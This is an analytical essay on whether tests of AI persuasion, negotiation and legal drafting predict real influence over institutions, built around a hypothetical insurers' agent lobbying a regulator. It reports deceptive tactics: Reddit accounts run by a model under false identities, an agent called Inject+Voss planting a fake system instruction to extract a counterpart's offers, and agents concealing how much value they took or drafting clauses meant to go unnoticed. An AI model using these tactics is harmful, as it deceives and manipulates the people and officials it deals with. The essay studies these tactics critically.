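Other studies have had similar results. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which an AI's effects on attitudes and behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-dense conversations were less effective at producing political action. In California, Ash, Galletta and Opocher gave voters a neutral chatbot with official information about the November 2024 ballot measures. It improved their ability to answer detailed questions but had no clear effect on whether or how they reported voting. The chatbot wasn't designed to persuade anyone, but the result shows that people can learn a good deal from an AI without acting differently.

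### What is left after months

Influence over institutions has to last, so the shift that remains later matters more than the shift a minute after the conversation. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), Lin and colleagues reported on conversations about elections in the United States, Canada and Poland and a ballot measure on psychedelics in Massachusetts. Roughly a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Changes in some beliefs seem to last longer. Linch describes an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction persisted two months later.

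In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again, and 2,782 people from the three attitude experiments, about two thirds of the total, repeated their ratings five to ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (14% of the original effect), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 (5%), which was indistinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, people received a new £1 bonus after about four and a half months, and neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, though their checks suggest that dropout does not explain the AI's remaining lead over humans.

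These figures are hard to reconcile with a constant rate of decay. An effect that lost two thirds of its size every month would be practically zero after ten months. At a constant rate, an effect with 14% left after ten months would have a half-life of about three and a half months and would keep 82% of its size after one month. Either the effects fade quickly at first and slowly afterwards, or the two studies used topics, models and countries too different for their results to be combined.

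A two-year forecast depends on the choice of decay curve. If Hackenburg and colleagues' effect keeps halving every three and a half months, 0.1 points will be left after 24 months. A power law, which flattens out over time, can pass through both results and would leave about 1.3 points. Nobody has data that could decide between the two curves, and a one-month follow-up is too short to do so.

A short test can still be useful if the effect shrinks, as long as the agents that did best at first are still ahead later. It is encouraging that the AI still led humans by 1.5 points at follow-up (with a confidence interval from 0.5 to 2.4). A lasting difference between two models would be harder to detect. If one beats the other by 2 points in the test and each keeps 14% of its effect, the difference months later is less than 0.3 points, which a follow-up of this size would be unlikely to detect.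 Evaluators therefore have some evidence that a large lead in a short test lasts, but almost none about small leads.

Fading attitudes also matter less when somebody makes a decision in the meantime. If the deputy commissioner approves the thirty-day definition a week after talking to the agent, the rule stays in force even if she has returned to her old opinion by the spring. She would have to reopen the rule to undo it, and the insurers would object. But if the department takes eighteen months to decide, little of the first conversation's effect may be left. The agent could talk to her again. Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as a question for future research, since nobody knows whether they would restore the effect, add to it or start to annoy people.

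### Whether persuasion shows up in real campaigns

Three writers argued in the autumn of 2026 that these laboratory results have made little difference outside the laboratory. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks that being persuasive is easier than getting someone's attention, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include building relationships and shaping what large groups believe. He gives more weight to his impression of real-world effects than to the experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, makes the strongest claim, that persuasion in studies does not translate into persuasion in the world.

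Tadepalli's case is the easiest to check because it rests on specific evidence from the 2026 US midterm elections. For example, he writes that when a campaign used a chatbot to text voters, 1.7% responded, and only 10–20% of those stayed for an hour or more. Both figures come from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI*, but only the 1.7% describes a particular campaign. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, had about 400 conversations after his campaign sent 23,000 texts. A partner at Vector Political, a firm that sells this service, claimed the 10–20% figure for people who reply in general.

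Other reports suggest that Parsi's reply rate wasn't unusually low. Vector told CBS News that it had sent over 3 million texts and had over 35,000 conversations, a rate of about 1.2%. In Wisconsin, a group supporting a state supreme court candidate texted more than 1.1 million people and got over 10,000 responses, or about 0.9%, according to Wisconsin Public Radio. KERA News' *Political text messages could get more effective and annoying. Blame AI* (2026) gives a reply rate of 5–10% for Vector, but also reports that the firm sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, which is about 1%. Perhaps the higher figure includes people who reply once to opt out, or allows for several texts to the same person.

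A reply rate measures whether people start a conversation, not whether the conversation changes their minds. It may not even reflect the AI's writing, since a Republican strategist told KERA News that a human writes and sends the first text in almost all cases. The vendor also says that a tenth of the people who reply stay for an hour. If that is true, it could count in favour of AI persuasion, because those people spend four times as long with the chatbot as the typical laboratory participant did, although an hour of texting may include long gaps.

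It's possible to work out roughly what Parsi's campaign should have achieved if the laboratory results carried over perfectly. The average effect on everyone contacted is

share who reply × shift per conversation × share of the shift that lasts.

With a reply rate of 1.7% and a shift of 12.9 points, 14% of which lasts, the average lasting shift is 0.03 points. Even on the day of the conversation, the average would be only 0.2 points. No poll could detect a change that small, so we would expect to see no effect even if the chatbot was as persuasive as in the experiments. Tadepalli is right that nothing much happened, but this doesn't show that the experiments mismeasured persuasion.

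A persuasion score may predict little of the total effect. The formula multiplies reach by persuasiveness, so the two can be separated, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that exposure to digital content tends to vary far more than the persuasiveness of each exposure. Suppose reach varies four times as much as persuasiveness between agents, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the two are unrelated. Then persuasiveness correlates only 0.24 with the total effect, even if the test measures it without error. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that also suggests a limited effect. Including the price of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods, which is a useful saving but far from a revolution in campaigning.

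Tadepalli's other evidence from the midterms is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and the Republicans lost heavily. But these advertisements can't answer a viewer's objection or supply 37 claims chosen for one person, so their failure is weak evidence about persuasion in conversation. AI labels may also put viewers off. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* describes a study by a consultants' foundation in which voters distrusted videos that carried an AI disclaimer, including some that were real.

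He also argues that if AI messaging had worked, there would have been a late swing to the Republicans that the polls partly missed, whereas the polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. But polls go wrong for many reasons, including who agrees to answer and who turns out to vote. Dahl's measure of power also requires knowing how the Republicans would have done without the advertisements, which nobody knows. And Parsi, Vector and the Wisconsin group were all on the Democratic side, so one could use the same reasoning to credit their chatbots with the four points, which would be absurd given how few people they talked to.

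Foreign influence operations are a better example of AI persuasion failing. Tadepalli points to OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, in which none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such campaigns spread. Many operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. AI campaign calls also struggled to hold an audience in 2024. According to DT Next's *The year of the A.I. election that wasn’t*, a congressional candidate in Ohio tried an AI that made almost 1,000 calls in five minutes, and nearly everyone hung up within seconds of hearing that the caller was an AI volunteer. These systems are older, but better arguments wouldn't have helped once people had hung up.

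### A field result above the laboratory score

The evidence is mixed. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to talk them out of it. To test its models on this kind of argument, OpenAI had contractors rate the quality of replies by GPT-4o and by humans, and GPT-4o placed at about the 78th percentile. In 2025, researchers in Zurich secretly ran the same model on the forum itself, using accounts that posed as ordinary users. According to Linch, it changed people's minds at a rate that put it at the 98th percentile of real users. If both scales follow a normal distribution, this is about 1.3 standard deviations above OpenAI's result.

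The contractors judged how good an argument was, while the forum's users reported whether it had changed their minds. The forum accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers abandoned the study after a backlash, and an ethics committee is unlikely to approve a repeat. Part of the difference between the two scores therefore comes from deception that a laboratory isn't allowed to test. Linch argues that the deception makes the experiment more realistic, since people who use AI for illegitimate persuasion will lie too.

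Evaluators therefore can't discount laboratory scores by assuming that persuasion is always harder in the real world. Unlike the text campaigns, the forum had a willing audience, because its users had come to have their opinions challenged and chose to read the replies. The model did better than its test had suggested when people were already listening, but mostly failed when it had to find an audience. This fits Simon's view that attention is the main bottleneck, though one unpublished experiment on an unusual forum is weak evidence.

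Lying to an insurance department would probably work less well than lying on Reddit. An official can check whether the person writing to her is really a displaced homeowner, and if an association is caught inventing one, officials could stop listening to it for years. Some of what made the Reddit accounts effective would therefore hurt the insurers' campaign.

### From a volunteer's rating to an official's decision

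Even on r/ChangeMyView, the outcome was a change of opinion by someone with no decision to make. The deputy commissioner differs from the people in all these studies in several ways that affect how far the results apply to her.

Participants in these tests are paid for their attention, but the insurers cannot legally pay an official £12 an hour to read their agent's messages. A department that invites comments on a rule will read some of them, but it may read two hundred in an afternoon, and getting a meeting is also difficult. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a sustained 14-minute conversation would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey.

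Tadepalli adds that people who sign up for such studies probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. The evidence for this is mixed. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans, so the AI could win over some opponents. But attitudes to presidential candidates moved much less. CBS News reports that in Lin and colleagues' American experiment, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved Donald Trump's supporters by nearly 4 points, and one arguing for Trump moved Harris's supporters by 2.3. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) reports that about 1 in 25 Americans switched to supporting the chatbot's candidate, compared with 1 in 10 Canadians and Poles. The American conversations also lasted only about six minutes, so strength of belief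 may not explain the whole difference from the British policy results.

An official who has publicly defended the sixty-day rule is probably closer to a committed partisan than to a volunteer who had never thought about vacant homes before the test. She also knows more about the subject. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, the AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among people at the 25th percentile of knowledge about the issue and 5.4 at the 75th. The AI kept most of its lead among the better-informed people, but someone who helped to write the rule is far outside that range.

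The official's decision is also yes or no, while a persuasion test measures agreement on a scale. Suppose she will change the rule only if her agreement reaches 70 out of 100. An agent that raises it by 13 points will succeed if she starts at 60 but not if she starts at 40. Across many officials, a more persuasive agent should still get more of them to change the rule, but how many more depends on how many start close to 70.

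Although Hackenburg and colleagues present persuasion as a contest, each of their participants heard from only one side. The landlords and consumer groups will also write to the department, and they have every reason to check the agent's claims. This could matter a great deal for an agent whose advantage comes from making more claims than a human can, whether or not they are true. CBS News describes a study in the journal *Science* in which chatbots became less accurate the harder they tried to persuade people. Volunteers rarely noticed such errors, but an opponent with a lawyer would. The other side may also have an AI as good as the insurers', which could cancel out much of the advantage. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that in such contests the power might pass to the companies that build the systems, since they can decide which positions their models will argue for.

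Finally, participants in these trials did not have to justify their choices, such as moving a rating from 45 to 60 on Prolific, and the most anyone could lose in the donation experiment was £1. The deputy commissioner may have to give written reasons for the new definition, defend it before legislators and see it challenged in court. She might privately agree with everything the agent wrote and still leave the rule alone, because she doesn't want to explain to a reporter why a family lost its cover after thirty-one days. Accountability could also help the agent if she already wants to make the change and lacks only a respectable argument for it. None of these trials measured either effect.

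## Negotiation tests and bargaining with the same people again

The insurers' agent can offer the landlords something in return for dropping their objection, instead of having to out-argue them. Negotiation tests measure how well a model makes such deals, usually in a single negotiation with a counterpart it has never met and won't meet again. But in a two-year campaign, the agent would face the same landlords' association over this rule, probably over the next one, and perhaps in court.

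### What a one-off test scores

The simplest tests involve only a price. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, had one model buy household products from another. The buyer has a private budget B and the seller a private cost C. If B is higher than C and the two agree on a price P, the buyer's score is

(B − P) / (B − C).

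A buyer with a budget of $50 who pays $35 for something that cost the seller $30 scores 0.75. A buyer who reaches no agreement scores 0, and one who offers more than the budget scores −1.

This formula measures value claimed, the share of the available gain that one side keeps. Liu and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to maximise it. The model first learned to open with very low offers. Many talks then broke down, until it learned to persuade sellers. It eventually claimed more than models over ten times its size. Each negotiation started afresh, so training gave the model no incentive to show restraint.

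When there are several issues, negotiators can also create value, because each side can give way on whatever matters less to it. Suppose the insurers and the landlords bargain over the vacancy threshold and over how much written notice an owner gets before cover shrinks. Moving the threshold from sixty days to thirty is worth 80 points to the insurers and lowers the landlords' score by 30. Thirty days' notice is worth 70 points to the landlords and lowers the insurers' score by 20. Points for terms in between are proportional, and the old rule stays if the talks fail.

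| Outcome | Insurers | Landlords | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal: 60 days, no notice | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Even split: 45 days, 15 days' notice | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Trade: 30 days, 30 days' notice | 80 | 70 | 150 |
| Hard bargain: 30 days, 15 days' notice | 90 | 35 | 125 |

Trading creates 50 points more than splitting each issue down the middle, and both sides gain. Compared with trading, the hard bargain gives the insurers 10 more points and the landlords 35 fewer, so joint value falls by 25. The landlords should still accept it, since it leaves them with 35 points and they would get only 30 without a deal. An evaluator who scores only value claimed would rank the hard bargainer above the trader, while one who scores joint value would rank the trader higher.

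Many tests also record how often an agent reaches a deal and how satisfied its counterpart is with the deal, the process and the relationship (the counterpart's "subjective value"). Curhan, Elfenbein and Xu (2006), in *What do people value when they negotiate?*, built the standard questionnaire for measuring subjective value. They collected 20 kinds of things that people valued in negotiations, which experts sorted into four groups: feelings about the outcome, oneself, the process and the relationship.

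### Warm and dominant agents

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition led by MIT researchers that used all of these measures. People around the world wrote instructions for an AI negotiator. Each agent then negotiated with every other in three scenarios: the sale of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so any differences came from their instructions. The first version of the paper reported about 120,000 negotiations. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), the version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000.

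Each set of instructions got two scores from 0 to 100, one for warmth, which includes friendliness and empathy, and one for dominance. The table shows what the regressions in the first version imply for bargaining over several issues.

| Measure | Warmth, from 0 to 100 | Dominance, from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Own points, counting failed talks | +259 | No clear effect |
| Joint value, counting failed talks | +547 | No clear effect |
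| Own points, deals only | −61 | +41 |
| Joint value, deals only | No clear effect | −11 |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals. For an agent with no dominance, the predicted deal rate rises from about 57% at the bottom of the warmth scale to about 73% at the top. In completed deals, warm agents got slightly worse terms and dominant agents got slightly better ones, but neither trait clearly changed how much value agents claimed when only a price was at stake.

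The vacancy example shows how much failed talks matter. Suppose one agent always gets the trade, worth 80 points, while another gets 90 when its hard bargain succeeds and 20 when the landlords walk away. The hard bargainer has to close more than about 86% of its deals to come out ahead, even if it never meets the landlords again.

These tendencies are weak, though, as warmth and dominance together accounted for less than 1% of the variation in points across negotiations. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. For example, a homeowner who needs insurance may put up with a rude insurer, whereas a landlords' association can go back to opposing the rule.

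The first version of the paper and a later one both report that warmth helps agents reach deals and dominance helps them claim value, but only the first includes evidence about people. It drew on 1,550 negotiations between the agents and 259 humans, and reported a correlation of 0.54 between the satisfaction ratings of humans and those of AI counterparts as a sign that the results would generalise to people. The later version describes the study as covering only negotiations between AIs, and leaves humans to future research.

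Some high scores came from tricks that probably wouldn't work on a person. An agent called Inject+Voss sent its counterpart what looked like a system instruction to list its offers from first to last, with a promise that the answers would stay hidden. It was among the best at claiming value, but its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 12%. The landlords' lawyer would ignore such a message and probably tell people about it. But claiming value and satisfying counterparts don't always conflict. The agent that earned the most points in multi-issue bargaining worked through its goals, limits and likely concessions before it started, and its counterparts were the second most satisfied in the competition.

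### What stronger models take from weaker ones

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues compared models rather than instructions, using more than 30 models in over 5,000 games. There were three types of game, in which players divided items, negotiated a treaty, or decided which shared projects to fund. The researchers measured each model's general capability by its rating on LMArena, a site where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

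*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that with stronger models, the players together got more of the available value. Stronger models also extracted more from weaker counterparts, and play shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of current frontier models. Letting a model reason for longer did not reliably improve its bargaining. When competition was high, greater capability no longer brought steady gains.

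Calling a result exploitative requires a standard of fairness. For two of the games, the Princeton thesis behind the study, also called *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), uses the Nash bargaining solution, which is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over no deal. For the vacancy rule, the trade gives (80 − 20) × (70 − 30) = 2,400, the even split gives 600 and the hard bargain gives 350. The trade has the highest product, so it is the fair benchmark, and the hard bargainer takes 10 points more than its fair share.

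The thesis found the strongest signs of exploitation in dividing items and in diplomatic accords. Zhang and colleagues, by contrast, describe treaty bargaining as the game that holds up best when models differ in capability. We can therefore be more confident that stronger models take more than about which kinds of negotiation they do it in. If the landlords rely on a cheaper, weaker model than the insurers, they may well get a better deal than two weak models would have reached, but an unfairly small share of it. A test that scores models on the value they claim would count the insurers' unfair gain as skill.

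### When a hard bargain costs more later

Suppose the two associations will negotiate again over rules with similar stakes. If the agent makes the trade, the landlords keep trading and the insurers get 80 points each time. If it drives the hard bargain, the landlords work out what happened, and from then on they hide their priorities and insist on an even split, which gives the insurers 50 points each time.

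| Negotiations so far | Hard bargainer's total | Trader's total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 | 140 | 160 |
| 5 | 290 | 400 |

The ranking reverses at the second negotiation. Whether an agent should expect to get that far depends on the chance of meeting again. Let g be the extra gain from a hard bargain now, l the loss in each later negotiation, and δ the probability, after each negotiation, that there will be another. The expected number of later negotiations is δ/(1 − δ), so the hard bargain costs more than it gains if

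l × δ/(1 − δ) > g, which is the same as δ > g/(g + l).

Here g is 10 and l is 30, so the threshold is 10/40, or 25%. If the chance of another negotiation is higher than that each time, the trader does better on average. If resentment is milder and the insurers lose only 2 points each time, the threshold rises to 10/12, or 83%.

The loss also depends on the landlords finding out how much was taken. If they find out with probability q, the expected loss is multiplied by q. When δ is 0.5, the insurers can expect one more negotiation, and the hard bargain is worthwhile as long as q is below a third. An agent that hides how much it took could therefore beat the trader over several rounds as well.

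Agents that are too generous can also do worse when they bargain with the same people again. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) found that agents based on GPT-4o could gain as much as humans did, but they tended to make concessions that the other side would accept, while humans leaned towards exchanges limited by fairness. The paper warns that agents that concede too readily invite exploitation in ongoing relationships. Two negotiators with the same score on a single test could therefore get very different results in a second round.

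Bargaining with the same landlords again can also help the agent, because it can learn what they care about and offer better trades next time. Current models may gain little from this. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that models often infer a partner's preferences accurately and early, but do not reliably use them to trade one concession for another.

### How people treat a negotiator they know about

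The 30-point loss in the example is invented, but experiments with people suggest that such losses are real. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) had relative novices bargain by email with more experienced negotiators. The researchers told half the novices that their counterpart was an expert in claiming value. Those novices judged their counterpart's intentions more harshly, fought harder for their own share and used fewer tactics aimed at joint gains. As a result, the pairs created less value. The experienced negotiators got more for themselves only when they did not have this reputation.

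The effect of bargaining skill depended on what the other side had heard about the experts. A one-off test with an uninformed counterpart measures the skill where it helps most. The reputation in the experiment was fictitious, so the experts' actual conduct cannot explain the result. A real reputation would take longer to form and might help in some disputes, for instance if opponents give up early because they expect no concessions.

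Satisfaction with one negotiation also seems to predict results in the next. *The objective value of subjective value* (Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft, 2010) followed negotiators through two rounds. Those who felt better about the first round got better individual and joint results in the second, even after allowing for the first round's economic result. They were also more willing to negotiate with the same counterpart again, while the economic result was not associated with that willingness. This could be a slight drawback for the insurers, because satisfied landlords may negotiate better for themselves. The insurers benefit if the joint gain grows by enough, or if the landlords would otherwise have refused to meet them.

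Curhan, Elfenbein and Kilduff (2009), in *Getting Off on the Right Foot*, surveyed employees who had negotiated a job offer. Higher subjective value from that negotiation predicted more satisfaction with pay and with the job, and less intention to leave, one year later. The economic terms that employees had won had no apparent effect on any of these outcomes.

A survey like this can't rule out that some people are easier to please, both in a negotiation and in a job. The study also measured whether people intended to leave, not whether they left. An employee deals with the employer every day, while the landlords might hear from the insurers twice a year, so the landlords' memory of one negotiation could fade faster or matter less.

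### Whether skill carries over to new partners

Defenders of one-off tests can point to evidence that negotiators perform at a similar level from one negotiation to the next. Program on Negotiation's *Conflict Management and Negotiation* attributes this finding to research published in 2008 by Hillary Anger Elfenbein and colleagues. People with a positive attitude and high expectations tended to do well.

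For decades, most researchers thought individual differences hardly mattered in negotiation. Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013), in *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, traced this belief to an early review based on limited data. When they pooled the available studies, cognitive ability, emotional intelligence and many personality traits predicted outcomes, including every Big Five trait except conscientiousness. The effects were stronger in field data than in the laboratory, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to extrapolate from a test.

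Even so, *Individual differences in negotiation* (Elfenbein, 2021) describes the empirical results as relatively weak and argues that any explanation has to include both negotiators. A person may consistently do well even if no measurable trait explains much of their success. *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues) adds that someone's characteristics may suit one counterpart and not another.

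AI agents show a similar mixture. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* used 5 to 10 short scenarios to forecast how models would choose in other strategic games, and explained 51% of the variation on average. That is a good result for so little testing, although the games were of the same general kind as the scenarios. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) studied supply-chain bargaining between models and found that the company behind a model was a more reliable predictor of which side gained than the model's capability rank. The level of patience set in an agent's instructions mattered most, accounting for 90% of the explained variance in how the two sides divided the surplus. The insurers could change that instruction in a minute, and the agent's earlier score would then no longer describe how it bargains.

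A more basic problem with using consistency to defend the tests is that an agent can consistently take 90 points from each of twenty associations it has never met, and all twenty may refuse to trade with it next time. Vaccaro and colleagues calculated that 100 to 200 negotiations per agent were typically enough to pick the same winner in at least 95% of simulated competitions. Their ranking is therefore reliable only for first meetings, and running more of these would not improve its forecast of second meetings.

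### Adding satisfaction to the score

If hard bargains backfire because they leave people dissatisfied, a test can help correct for this by measuring dissatisfaction right after the negotiation and including it in the score, as the MIT competition did. Doing so lowered the ranking of Inject+Voss, and the two-round experiment suggests that satisfaction helps predict how the next negotiation will go, beyond what the economic result can predict.

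But the evaluator still has to decide how much weight to give satisfaction, which depends on the client's future dealings with the other side. In the vacancy example, the expected later loss from the hard bargain is about 3 points if δ is 0.1, 30 points if it is 0.5 and 270 points if it is 0.9. A weight that suits someone selling a chair would be far too low for two associations that meet every year. Dawes's finding that weights seldom matter is less help here, because a harder bargain tends to raise one score and lower the other. If the two scores, X and Y, correlate at −0.5, for example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at only 0.50.

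Who gives the rating also matters. In the first version of the MIT results, AI counterparts' satisfaction in multi-issue bargaining had a typical spread of 1.56 points across all negotiations, but only 0.25 among those that ended in a deal. Warm agents' advantage on this measure also nearly disappeared in that second group. The ratings mostly reflected whether there was a deal, which the evaluator already knew. A human landlord might distinguish more sharply between a fair deal and a bad one, but human ratings cost more to collect.

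Even an honest human rating is collected too early to reflect what the counterpart learns later. One successful agent in the competition, Therapist 2.0, was instructed to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much value as possible from the deal. Its counterparts were satisfied. The landlords might also be satisfied on the day they sign, since the agent was charming and 35 points is better than 30. A few months later, one of their members may work out that the insurers could have given thirty days' notice while losing only 10 points.

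A rating taken at the end of an episode also can't measure whether the agent keeps promises that come due later. If the agent promises the landlords in month three not to ask for a shorter threshold next year, their satisfaction depends on believing it. Whether the agent remembers and keeps that promise will affect the next negotiation far more than its tone in this one.

A second negotiation with the same counterpart, with both sides remembering the first, would test this more directly and might add only minutes. The evaluator could then measure l instead of guessing it from a questionnaire. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only one-off negotiations, but they propose research like this as agents acquire better memory. Two rounds would still involve only one counterpart, so the test would not capture how landlords who felt cheated could warn the consumer groups and the department, much as players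 warn each other in multiplayer games such as Diplomacy.

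## Legal drafting tests and whose text becomes law

If the agent and the landlords settle on thirty days plus a notice period, someone still has to turn the deal into legal text. A current model can do that in about a minute, and the result would probably score well on a drafting test. But the text has no force until someone with the right to propose it does so and others adopt it. For it to work as the insurers intended, the officials and judges who apply it must also read it that way.

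### How evaluators grade a draft

In a drafting test, a model writes a document from a brief, often with reference documents attached. A grader then either scores the document against a rubric, a checklist written for that task, or compares it with another document without knowing who wrote either. *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, uses blind comparison and includes lawyers among its occupations. Experts in each occupation ranked the documents, spending over an hour on each comparison on average. Across all occupations, two experts agreed 71% of the time. If every expert has the same chance of picking the better document, and they make mistakes independently, that chance is about 82%. An automated grader was faster and cheaper and agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

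Some evaluators now leave the comparison to an AI judge. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training agents on professional tasks, prints the judge's instructions for a successor test called GDPval-AA. The judge considers correctness, completeness, usability, professional quality and faithfulness to the request. On this test, WorkPilot-27B scored 1612 and Qwen3.6-27B, a model of similar size, scored 975. Under the usual formula for such ratings, WorkPilot should win about 97% of comparisons between the two. The ratings cover many professions, so they don't show how much the two models differ at legal work.

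Rubrics reward similar qualities. Legal experts wrote about 19 rubric items per task for *LexRubric* (2026), and roughly a third of the items concern legal accuracy. Others cover clear reasoning and whether the answer includes the key facts. *JudgmentBench* (2026) tests how well rubrics and comparisons each recover a quality ranking that the researchers built in beforehand. One of its tasks is to make an indemnification clause, which settles who pays for certain losses, more favourable to the client. The rubric for that task has six criteria.

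AI does well on such tests. LawSites (2025), a legal technology news site, reported a study in which AI tools matched or exceeded in-house commercial lawyers at drafting contracts. Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report* (2025) compared four legal AI products with lawyers who, according to LawSites, thought they were doing ordinary client work. Its closest task to drafting was redlining, or marking changes on an existing document. Alexander (2026), in *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, reports that attorneys reviewed Thomson Reuters' legal AI on 50 complex tasks, but he works for the company, and a vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence.

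Most of these tasks involve contracts, memos or research for private clients. *The Death of the Legal Author* (2026) finds AI's drafting impressive mainly in private law and describes commercially available models as limited at drafting laws. Tests of drafting statutes or regulations are hard to find. Perhaps the closest is *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), which gave six models 15 changes to Romanian law and asked them to write the official memorandum explaining each one. An AI judge rated how many of the real memorandum's arguments the model had included, whether its facts matched and how close the two texts were overall. A model could therefore get full marks by predicting how the government had justified a law, without drafting any of it.

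The graders in all these tests read the document and know what the client wanted, but a legislator may not read it at all, and a judge may have to decide what it means years later, with opposing lawyers arguing for different readings.

### Clauses that matter more than the number

The thirty-day threshold is the most visible part of the insurers' proposal, but the agent could gain as much from clauses that attract less attention.

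A definition determines whom a rule covers. The Next Web's *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (2026) gives the example of a bill that defines "state" as only the 50 states, which can exclude Washington DC and tribal nations from a federal programme. The insurers could keep the sixty days unchanged but define a home as occupied only if somebody sleeps there. A house under renovation would then count as vacant even if builders came every day.

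A clause that delegates authority lets an official decide later. If the rule allows thirty days "or any other period the commissioner approves", the insurers can ask for fifteen days next year without reopening the rule. The consumer groups could use the same clause to get ninety days under a new commissioner. The clause's value depends on who will hold the office, which a grader cannot know.

Default rules settle what happens if nobody acts. Suppose insurers must file new policy terms with the department, and the terms take effect unless it objects within thirty days. An understaffed department will let through some terms that it would have rejected if it had reviewed them. Insurers could also write the rule to presume that a home is vacant unless its owner proves otherwise, which would favor the insurers because many owners will have kept no records.

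Finally, drafters can make a law hard to repeal. One legislature generally can't stop the next from repealing an ordinary statute, and a department can usually change a rule by the same procedure it used to make the rule. Drafters try to overcome these limits by giving officials terms that outlast the government that appointed them, or by tying the law to contracts. The US Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, although courts allow exceptions.

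The effect of all these clauses depends on who interprets them. The Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision reduced the deference courts give to agencies, as Noveck (2025) describes in testimony to Congress. A favorable interpretation by a federal agency therefore helps a drafter less than it used to. State courts have their own rules on deference, so the insurers' agent would have to draft for the judges in its state as well as for the department.

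An evaluator could ask a model to draft any of these clauses and check whether it does so correctly. But graders using a rubric give credit for clarity, and some clauses are more likely to become law if nobody notices what they do.

### The same bill in different states

Model bills, which interest groups write and offer to legislators in many states, come close to a natural experiment on drafting because different legislatures consider nearly the same text. The Center for Public Integrity, USA Today and the Arizona Republic published a two-year investigation of these bills in 2019. Reporters at the newspapers compared nearly a million bills with known models and found at least 10,000 that legislators had copied almost entirely over eight years. More than 2,100 of those became law.

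The investigation followed several bills from state to state. The National Press Foundation's *Tracking Copycat Bills* describes another bill, written for car dealers. Four more states were still considering it when a journalist traced it.

| Model bill | States where legislators introduced it | States where it became law |
|---|---|---|
| Asbestos Transparency Act | At least 32 | 12 |
| Campus Free Speech Act | 13 | 2 |
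| Sale of recalled used cars | 11 | 2 |

A drafting test would give each of these bills about the same score in every state, yet each passed in some states and not in others. Apart from local edits, the reasons for the difference must lie outside the text.

About a fifth of the copied bills became law, a rate similar to that of ordinary bills. Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin's *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse* estimates that between 1995 and 2013 business-drafted models were the source of about 0.8% of bills introduced in the states and 0.7% of those enacted. If professional drafting had helped these bills pass, their share should have been higher among enacted bills than among introduced ones, but it was about the same. However, business groups may have proposed more controversial policies than the average sponsor, which would hide any benefit from better drafting.

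The strongest evidence on who adopts such bills concerns the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), where companies and mostly Republican state legislators write model bills together. Hertel-Fernandez (2014), in *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?*, used a leaked ALEC list of 231 state enactments in 1995 and a survey of legislators from that year. His regression predicts 14 ALEC laws in the state whose legislators spent the least time on policy compared with campaigning and helping constituents, and about two in the state where they spent the most. It predicts eight in the most conservative state and three in the most liberal. He argues that a ready-made bill saves work for legislators who already agree with it but have little time or staff.

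He also examined whether ideology and professionalism (pay, resources and length of session) reinforce each other. In the most conservative state, the model predicts 11 more ALEC laws if the legislature has the lowest level of professionalism than if it has the highest. In the most liberal state the difference is only three, and it could be due to chance. The difference would be larger in the conservative state even without an interaction term, because the regression uses the logarithm of the number of laws, so the same proportional change produces more laws where there were more to begin with. The additional interaction term was close to zero and not statistically significant. The effects of ideology and professionalism therefore look separable on a logarithmic scale, though 49 states are too few to be confident.

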